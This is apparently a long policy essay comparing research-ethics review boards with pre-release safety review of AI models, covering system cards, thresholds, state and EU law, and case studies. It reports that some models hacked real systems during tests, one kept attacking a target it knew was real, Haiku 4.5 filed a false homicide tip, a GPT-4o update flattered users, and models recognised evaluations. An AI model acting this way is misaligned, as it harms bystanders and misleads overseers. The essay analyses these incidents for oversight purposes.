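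The word list is the weakest part of the method. It includes "surveillance" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "office", "street", "recommend" and "pedestrian". A patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would count, and a simple word search would also count a patent that uses the phrase "on the other hand". The researchers checked ten random patents for each word and dropped the words that seemed unreliable, but a word that was misleading one time in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing no errors in a sample of ten. The researchers regard their counts as lower bounds, because they could search only the abstract for a few patents and because authors may not mention surveillance.

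Kalluri and colleagues also define surveillance very broadly, as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people, whatever the purpose. In *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, Castro (2023) complained that privacy activists use the phrase "surveillance technology" too loosely. Castro was responding to a remark by the president of the messaging app Signal, not to this study, but the objection applies to it. Kalluri and colleagues would reply that people who know they can be watched may censor themselves, even if nobody misuses the pictures.

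A narrower definition gives a very different result. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) counted only papers on six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and person re-identification. They found about 14,000 among roughly 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%, and the share hardly changed over that period. Their count was deliberately cautious and left out general methods that are useful for surveillance but also have many other uses.

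The 5.5% and the 79% are shares of different things, since the higher figure covers only papers that a patent had cited. But most of the disagreement is over whether general methods count as surveillance research. A better way to find objects in a picture helps both a prison camera and a self-driving car, and whether to call it surveillance research is partly a question of values. If a review board used the broad definition, reviewers would have to flag most of the field, and the organisers would learn almost nothing from a flag. But reviewers using the narrow definition would miss general methods that may matter just as much to a police state.

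Neither study measures harm. A company may never build what it patents, and customers may use the product for something harmless, such as unlocking their own phones. The patent study also cannot test reviewers' judgement, because nearly all of its papers came out before NeurIPS first tried ethics review in 2020.

### What cases chosen by outcome cannot show

Studying only research that was misused makes warning signs look more useful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that journals published 1,000 papers on new mood-altering compounds, that 800 of them reported strong effects in animals, and that drug makers copied compounds from five of those 800. Anyone who studied only the five would find the same warning sign every time and might wonder how the reviewers had ignored it, but would not see the 795 other papers that had the same sign. A reviewer who acted on it would have flagged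 800 papers to catch five.

Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. To someone who has read about Chinese police cameras, the US Army's support for the Duke project looks like an obvious clue, but the Army also funds a great deal of research that nobody worries about. A fairer test would be to mix the original proposals with similar ones that led to no known harm and ask experts which they would flag, without telling them what happened.

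Misuse that is easy to trace is also more likely to be recorded. Harvey could identify users of the Duke videos because they named the dataset in their own papers, and Nichols learned about the legal highs because their maker talked to a newspaper. A fraudster or a secret police force has no reason to do either. Known cases may therefore come disproportionately from people who thought they were doing nothing wrong, or at least nothing illegal.

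Someone else might have made the same discovery, in which case stopping the original paper would have delayed the harm rather than prevented it. A reviewer would still have been right to flag the paper, since the risk was real, but the flag would have achieved less. This argument is strongest for Cambridge Analytica, which used standard tools, and weakest for the Duke videos, because few other groups had similar footage of people filmed from several cameras.

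AI conferences are well placed to avoid most of these problems because they have records of which papers reviewers flagged and which they did not. Kalluri and colleagues estimate that a patent typically appears three to four years after the paper it cites, so the papers NeurIPS reviewed in 2021 are now old enough to follow up. The organisers could trace the patents, products and reported abuses that followed from the 265 flagged papers and from a random sample of the rest. People who did not know which papers had been flagged could then judge which uses were harmful. The study would not detect secret uses, but it would count both flagged papers with no known harmful use and harmful uses of papers that reviewers had not flagged.

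## Safety review of AI models before release

AI companies test a finished model before the public can use it, so they can still withhold it, whereas a conference cannot withhold a paper that is already online. For some dangers, the company's review is the only one, because university boards rarely see AI research and the federal policy of July 2026 does not cover most purely computational work on biological design.

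### From test results to a system card

The largest companies follow much the same steps when they review a model before release. Staff first measure how much the model could help someone cause harm, for instance by giving it laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons or a simulated computer network to break into. They then compare the results with thresholds the company set beforehand in a published safety policy. If the model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add protections before release, such as tighter security for the model's parameters or software that blocks dangerous answers.

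Some thresholds are hard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate that developers sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. Tests also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. This had happened to Anthropic's best tests of research ability by August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on computer security. When a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it may apply the stricter precautions anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

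Testers then attack the safeguards and study how the model behaves when it works on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes tests with requests that break the company's usage rules, tests for cheating on tasks, and tests of safety when the models control a computer or write code.

Models increasingly recognise tests of their behaviour, which weakens those tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 about extreme test scenarios, including an attempted murder. Anthropic chose not to report the full results because the model had often written that it was in a test, and the company did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

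Outside organizations do some of the testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI monitor read the model's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the test results could be misleading. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run tests.

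Executives then decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and their results. Anthropic publishes one with each release and a broader risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The risk reports also cover some models that are never released. As the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report discusses one that is "somewhat more capable" than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's strongest public model. Anthropic intends to keep it for internal use, so a review triggered only by a planned release would have missed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

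In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four stages over nine months because it feared misuse.

### Who can stop a release

A company's executives can stop a release, and usually no one else has to approve a release. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a launch. At Anthropic, a body of trustees can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

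Outside evaluators cannot veto a model's release, and until recently some had little access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and further work by SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, but that the company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

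*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which Gyges thinks would disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges is right that METR cannot stop anything, but METR has published criticism of two successive Anthropic risk reports. No outsider has published anything comparable about the health department's review of pandemic pathogens.

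American state laws mostly require disclosure, and none of the three described here requires official approval before a model is released. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028.

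The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and companies that sign it commit not to release a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not license models before release.

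No US federal law requires a safety review before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and other companies have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Officials can still intervene quickly after a release. In June 2026 they ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched off both for all its customers, as B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026) reports. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, and the government had not formally reviewed its release.

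Developers must also report serious incidents. The deadline in California is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Under the EU code, developers have two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

These duties are narrow. Most of California's definition of a critical incident concerns deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary fraud, propaganda and most hacking would fall well short of that, so the public learns about them mainly when a company chooses to disclose them.

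### Claude Mythos Preview and the leap in hacking

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. The company said it had found a leap in the model's hacking ability. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington policy institute CSIS, the model had discovered and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. It still published the model's *System Card* (2026) on the day of the announcement.

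This is the clearest case on record of a review catching a danger before an AI model's release, if the danger was real. Sceptics suspected it was exaggerated, because OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5, scored about as well on several tests and its launch caused no disaster. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

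For the second skill, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the confusion arose because testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because several benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, also found an improvement over earlier models, most clearly in multi-stage simulated attacks.

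The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and spending that much on looking for flaws will turn up more of them. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

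So the flag was justified, at least for exploits. The effect of the restriction is much harder to judge. If other developers kept progressing at the same rate, Anthropic gave defenders a head start of several months at most. The decision also seems to have depended more on executives' judgement than on a threshold. thezvi observes that even the August risk report left hacking out of its core threat models.

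The head start was in fact shorter. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that send some risky requests to a weaker model. The government's order followed within days, amid a dispute over software flaws that the model could find if someone got past those safeguards. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them too. Gizmodo thought this odd from a company that had advertised the same class of model as uniquely dangerous. Both positions could be true, because a model may be dangerous in general even if the flaws in dispute are trivial. The suspension had ended by October, when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) again listed Fable 5 among the company's general-release models.

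### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published an explanation of what its reviewers had missed on 2 May.

An updated OpenAI model did well on the standard tests before release, and people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had no score to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

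The harm was unintended, as with the hospital algorithm, and did not involve misuse of the model. The reviewers partly recognised the problem, since testers were uneasy about the model, though they did not formally flag it. OpenAI overrode their concerns because the measurements supported release. The company has since said that it will treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch. Because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, the company could replace the faulty version for every user within days, which no journal editor can do with a published paper.

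### Models that acted on real systems during tests

In 2026 the testing began to affect outsiders. Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated network, usually with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the simulation connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

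Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of test runs and found three incidents, but missed a fourth, from January, because the search overlooked some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap only while gathering material for METR. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages, with an AI model reviewing the 9.2 million that the first stage had picked out. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

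Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If that rate held everywhere, a thousand test runs before release would have had only a 2% chance of including one. But the rate depends heavily on the set-up, so a low rate in one test is poor evidence about what the model will do in another. According to Anthropic, when AISI tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise with internet access deliberately left on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%).

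On 9 October Anthropic published a report on less serious cases from its own tests and internal use. Claude models had run commands on outside servers through flaws in the servers' software, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company considered the real-world impact minimal, and notified the White House and every agency involved.

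In the best-known case, a company was slow to notice what its model had done. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through tasks it had made up for randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form and claimed to have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade anything destructive but "did not rule out form submissions".

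Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it nine days after that, on 7 October, and called the delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains, and this prevented the harm.

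Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, published nine months before the tip, covers the model's safety when it works autonomously. Anthropic had therefore considered the general risk before release, but a test for dramatic misconduct may not reveal that a model will fill in a form because it has been told to find something to do.

All these cases are model behaviour, not misuse, since no person was trying to cause harm. Most are not downstream harm either. They happened while the company or its partners were studying the models, and the people affected were bystanders. If a customer had given Haiku 4.5 the same task, the false tip would have been downstream harm.

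Anthropic argues that the behaviour in the four serious incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, and some tried to stop. But when staff edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that it might do real harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks an action and alerts a human when a model probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets online. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training. After the false tip was discovered, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring works. AISI no longer gives models internet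 access by default in its hacking tests.

### A risk report that understated the pace of research

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR also read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

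The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. "About two" would have been a fair summary, whereas "not yet" suggested that the company could tell which side of 2 it was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

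METR (2026) had also criticised the previous report, from February, concluding in May that it did not adequately support its verdict on the same risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought offered little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

The error was in measuring a danger that had not yet caused any harm, and it involved no misuse or model misbehavior. It counts as a miss only in the sense that a warning may have come late. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believed by early November that Anthropic had passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

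Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

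### What companies tested for and what people did

AI companies can see how people use their models, and they publish threat reports about some of the misuse they stop. This section compares those reports with the companies' system cards. For the three Anthropic cases below, it uses the May 2025 card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company's main card at the time. For OpenAI, it uses the August 2024 card for GPT-4o.

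| Misuse | Threat report | Risk named in the system card? | Formal threshold for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data from at least 17 organisations, followed by extortion | Anthropic, August 2025 | Yes, as hacking and malicious coding | No |
| A Chinese state-backed group's spying on about 30 targets | Anthropic, November 2025 | Yes, as hacking | No |
| North Koreans using false identities to get remote jobs | Anthropic, August 2025 | Only in general, through tests of the usage rules | No |
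| Covert political propaganda | OpenAI, June 2025 | Yes, as persuasion | Until April 2025 |

In three of the four cases, the company had named the risk in some form. Hacking is the clearest example. Anthropic tested its models for hacking ability before release, then discovered criminals and spies using them to hack. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work in the spying campaign. The reviewers had recognised the general danger, but Anthropic's policy at the time set no level of hacking ability at which the company would have to do more. It was also not obvious that the company should have withheld the models, since the same skills help people defend their systems.

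OpenAI's treatment of propaganda is more debatable. The company tested how persuasive GPT-4o was and rated the risk from its text as medium, just above low. In April 2025 it stopped setting risk thresholds for persuasion and relied on its usage rules instead. Two months later it reported propaganda operations linked to China, Russia and Iran, among others. But most of them reached few real people, which suggests that OpenAI was right not to put propaganda in the same risk class as biological weapons.

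Thresholds are meant for catastrophes, while the 2025 threat reports mostly describe crime, spying and propaganda on a smaller scale. Leaving these smaller harms below the thresholds is a choice about priorities more than a failure of foresight. But the gap between the two kinds of harm may be narrowing. The blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, a survey by independent experts, treated AI-assisted hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real attacks by states in its 2026 edition.

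The reports contain no confirmed biological attack, the harm companies test hardest for. The safeguards may be working, or such attacks may simply be difficult and rare. Anthropic revealed in its August 2026 risk report that a classifier, a program meant to detect chemical and biological misuse, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is, which makes it harder to give the safeguards full credit. The company still rated the risk as no higher than low. The classifier was part of what made release acceptable, so a gap of that length means the reviewers had approved something other than what customers were using.

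Threat reports cover only the cases that a company found and chose to publish, and the company has reasons to prefer cases that make it look good.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs its own model can remedy flattery, false tips and faulty classifiers by monitoring users, repairing a safeguard or turning the model off. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model, even to remove its safeguards, and use it where the developer can't see. Preventing harm from these models therefore depends almost entirely on the review before release.

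OpenAI reviewed its gpt-oss models unusually thoroughly before releasing them in August 2025. Staff assumed that someone would try to make the models more dangerous, so they trained a version themselves to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Even that version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Outside experts commented on the method before the release.

Other developers have published much less. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the accompanying paper contained little about safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models that September, long after people had downloaded them. In one test that used a common technique for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center is part of the US government,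 which regards DeepSeek as a rival, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

The new laws do not treat open weights as a special danger. The EU's duties for the most capable models apply to both open and closed models. In the United States, California and New York place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a smaller company or a university could release a powerful open-weight model without meeting most of those duties.

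Open-weight models also limit what a company can achieve by holding back a closed model. Epoch AI reports a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising an already located flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and writing a working exploit is harder still. But once an open-weight model can do all three, holding back a closed model, as Anthropic did in April 2026, will no longer keep the ability from anyone.

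## Whether the record of research boards carries over to AI releases

Several recent writers have used the oversight of biology as a guide to AI. Joe Borelli, a former New York City councilman, argues in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the US government allowed gain-of-function research without adequate safeguards and risks doing the same with AI. He worries mostly about accidents, such as models that break into real systems. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues draw more detailed lessons from IRBs, biosafety committees and dual-use rules, and apply them to the biological data that developers use to train AI models. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) also recommends drawing lessons from biosecurity.

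The record of research review supports a pessimistic argument about AI:

1. Research boards have flagged few projects for possible misuse.
2. They flagged so few partly because they missed dangerous projects, and not only because such projects are rare or because scientists avoid them.
3. The misses have identifiable causes: narrow remits, reliance on scientists to refer their own work, uses that nobody could foresee, weak powers and a lack of follow-up.
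4. Predeployment review of AI models suffers from the same causes.

If all four claims are true, predeployment review should not be the main protection against misuse, though it could still be worth doing.

### Few flags for misuse

In biology, the numbers of flagged manuscripts and referred projects are very low. Editors at the Nature group flagged 28 of 74,000 manuscripts, and NIH referred four projects for pandemic-pathogen review in about seven years.

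Figures from AI conferences seem to contradict this. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 submissions flagged for ethical problems at ICLR, another large AI conference. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, although the conference was also growing. But reviewers at these conferences flag many kinds of problem. At NeurIPS, at most a fifth of flagged papers were flagged for harmful applications, and some of those applications were lawful.

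Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is a better counterexample. Its panel asked for further work on 39% of proposals and often raised dual use, which it was explicitly allowed to consider. The claim is true of the older boards, but the Stanford result suggests that reviewers raise misuse much more often when asked to look for it.

### Whether low counts mean misses

A low count could also mean there was little to find. Some scientists drop or change risky work before any reviewer sees it. Nearly one in six respondents to the 2007 survey said they had done this.

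Neither explanation accounts for what second checks found. Keyword searches at NeurIPS turned up worrying papers that no reviewer had flagged, and two committees that read the same 882 papers agreed on only three flags. Individual reviewers agreed even less often. Bengio and colleagues report that only eight of the 9,122 submissions in 2021 had a flag from more than one reviewer. Some reviewers may have seen no point in repeating a colleague's flag. But when Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 ICLR papers, they found that usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern at all.

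Biology has no comparable test. Many more institutions reported doing possible pandemic-pathogen research than had submitted projects for federal review, but they may have used a looser definition of that research. Someone who believes that dangerous biology is extremely rare can therefore reject this step of the argument without contradicting any published count. Reviews at AI conferences did miss problems, though the evidence covers ethical problems in general rather than misuse specifically.

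### Why reviews fail

Investigators found many of the causes by studying cases that had already gone wrong, so hindsight bias may have affected their findings. But most of the causes can also be seen in the rules. The Common Rule's instruction not to weigh long-range effects was in place decades before anyone trained a face-recognition program on dating profiles. The dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 covered only 15 agents, so a dangerous experiment with any other agent would fall outside them.

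American boards may miss later harms because they are not allowed to consider them or because they cannot foresee them, and it is hard to tell how much each cause matters. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) note in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that the United States is the only country that forbids its research ethics committees to consider downstream consequences. If that rule were the main problem, boards elsewhere should catch far more of these harms, but the editorial gives no figures from other countries. Waeiss and colleagues doubt that a wider remit would help much, because they consider such committees "ill-equipped to anticipate downstream consequences" and already short of staff and training. They recommend the Stanford process, which Levi helped to develop, as an alternative. Comparing similar projects reviewed by American and foreign boards would help to show which cause matters more.

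Bloomfield and colleagues blame vague standards and conflicts of interest. They object that dual-use policies asked scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", and that IRB members must judge the harms and benefits of studies far outside their own fields. They also think NIH, the largest funder of basic research, has delegated too much authority to institutions that cannot be objective about their own work.

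Nishi and colleagues provide the best evidence on weak powers and missing follow-up. They searched for later public versions of the 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from the ICLR conference, read 601 likely matches and confirmed 446. They then compared the part of each paper that had caused concern with the same part of the later version.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
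|---|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34% |
| A change in methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The authors in the last group had, for example, removed identifying details, obtained board approval or restricted access to their data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the later version. One researcher told the team that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers."

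Some of the flags were probably false alarms. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about 35% of the papers they examined. If the same share of these 446 flags were mistaken, and every real change followed a justified flag, authors would still have changed the research in only 26% of the justified cases. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of review. The team invited 25 researchers to interviews, but only three agreed, which is too few to say much about motives.

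A government could widen a board's remit, have someone else look for risky projects, strengthen the board's powers and pay for follow-up, but it could not make reviewers foresee a use that nobody has thought of. No one has measured what share of the harms that boards miss comes from unforeseeable uses. If it is most of them, better rules for prior review will achieve little.

### What AI reviewers can do that research boards cannot

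A dual-use committee has to judge an experiment from a proposal, before anyone knows the result, whereas AI developers can test the finished model by asking it to do the dangerous thing. They can run these tests with and without the model's safeguards, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. A model that has no dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests poses little risk. If a model has the abilities but reliably refuses to use them, a company may be able to offer it safely on its own computers, but releasing its parameters would be much riskier.

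Developers can also repeat the tests after release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an imaginary developer that keeps attacking its own released safeguards with tricks its testers find on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk approaches a preset limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access. A biosafety committee may review a project every year, but it cannot restrict a method that other laboratories have already copied.

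A company can first give a small group of trusted users access to an AI model. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a note on an article in TIME, says leading companies increasingly restrict their most capable models because of worries about hacking and biology. A company that runs the model itself can also watch for misuse, whereas a journal editor does not know who reads a paper or why.

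These advantages are large and make the comparison with IRBs look unfair, but they are smallest for models that design biological molecules. Lu and Lewis (2025) point out in *Governance strategies for biological AI* that computer tests alone cannot fully assess what such a model produces, because someone has to make the molecule or organism to find out whether it works. Testing a design for a more contagious virus would mean doing the experiment that dual-use rules are meant to prevent.

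### Why AI reviewers may still miss misuse

In US dual-use review, the scientist and the university must at least answer to a separate funder. An AI company usually decides for itself whether its product is safe enough to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this "grading their own homework" and proposes independent auditors instead. Auditors who depend on the companies for income would have a conflict of interest too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated.

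Commercial pressure makes this worse. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, saying it made little sense to bind itself alone while AI was advancing so fast. Harvard's Belfer Center also considers voluntary safety frameworks vulnerable to competition, and notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models or stopping their deployment.

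Unlike universities, companies have an incentive to look for misuse. If a criminal uses a company's model, the company may find the evidence in its own records and read about the crime in the newspapers. That also gives it a reason to keep quiet about what it finds.

Some of a model's abilities become apparent only after release, when users discover new ways to prompt it and developers connect it to new tools. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) therefore advises companies to keep checking whether such enhancements have raised the risk. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for monitoring new risks because its published framework described no way of finding them after release.

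Safeguards can also fail against an attack that nobody tried beforehand. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that the government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June after another company found a way around its safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests.

Open-weight models have none of the advantages that come from running the model on company computers. The US government's risk review excludes them, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, and this apparently includes capable Chinese models that many American firms use.

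The reasons research boards miss harms apply only partly to AI models that stay on a company's computers. Executives can stop a release, and they can follow up afterwards. But they refer their own product for review and judge it themselves, and their formal thresholds leave out most ordinary crime. They can foresee abilities that they know how to test, but they are not obviously better than biologists at foreseeing what people will do with those abilities. An open-weight release is much more like publishing a paper, and the record of research boards applies to it with few changes. The main difference is that reviewers can test the model before it is released.

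### Two calculations with invented numbers

Suppose developers release 1,000 models, people later seriously misuse ten of them, and review before release identifies 13% of those ten. The 13% is the rough estimate for NeurIPS, used here only as an illustration, and nobody has shown that it applies to AI companies.

On average, the review would catch 1.3 of the ten models (10 × 0.13) and miss 8.7. If each model had the same independent chance of being caught, the review would have about a one-in-four chance of catching none of them (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25).

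Doubling a weak review's sensitivity to 26% would still leave 7.4 misses. If the company instead kept the original review and added monitoring that stopped half of the missed cases before they did serious harm, about four would remain, although this monitoring would stop none for open-weight models.

A developer could fairly reply that experts who spend weeks attacking a model must do better than volunteers who read a paper between other duties. At a sensitivity of 90%, the review would miss only one of the ten. The case against relying on prior review therefore depends heavily on the review's sensitivity, which no company or government has published. Sensitivity also varies with the type of danger, since the same team might find 90% of models that can write exploits and 10% of those that will be useful for fraud.

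Suppose that 20 models have gone through review and release, and none has caused a disaster. If the true rate of disaster were 14% per release, each release would have an 86% chance of avoiding one, and the chance of 20 in a row would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance would be lower. So this record rules out rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, but it can't rule out 10% or 5%.

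The 14% figure is an upper limit, and a rate of zero would fit the same facts better. Twenty releases are too few to tell a very safe system from a fairly dangerous one. It would take about 300 clean releases to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

Even 300 releases might not be enough, because the calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk. New models can usually do more than old ones, so the absence of catastrophes from weaker models is poor evidence about the next model. Some developers have also released capable models with little published safety testing, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to those either. Without a difference in outcomes between reviewed and unreviewed releases, we can't tell whether review has prevented any catastrophes.

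### Three readings of the record

Some writers conclude that prior review needs more power. Sexton, who works for the Washington think tank Third Way, wants the United States to require an independent judgement on every frontier model before release, and to block those that fail. Sexton estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need at least $100 million a year to do its part, up from $15 million now. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would instead have the government license private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model, and that auditors paid by AI companies could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

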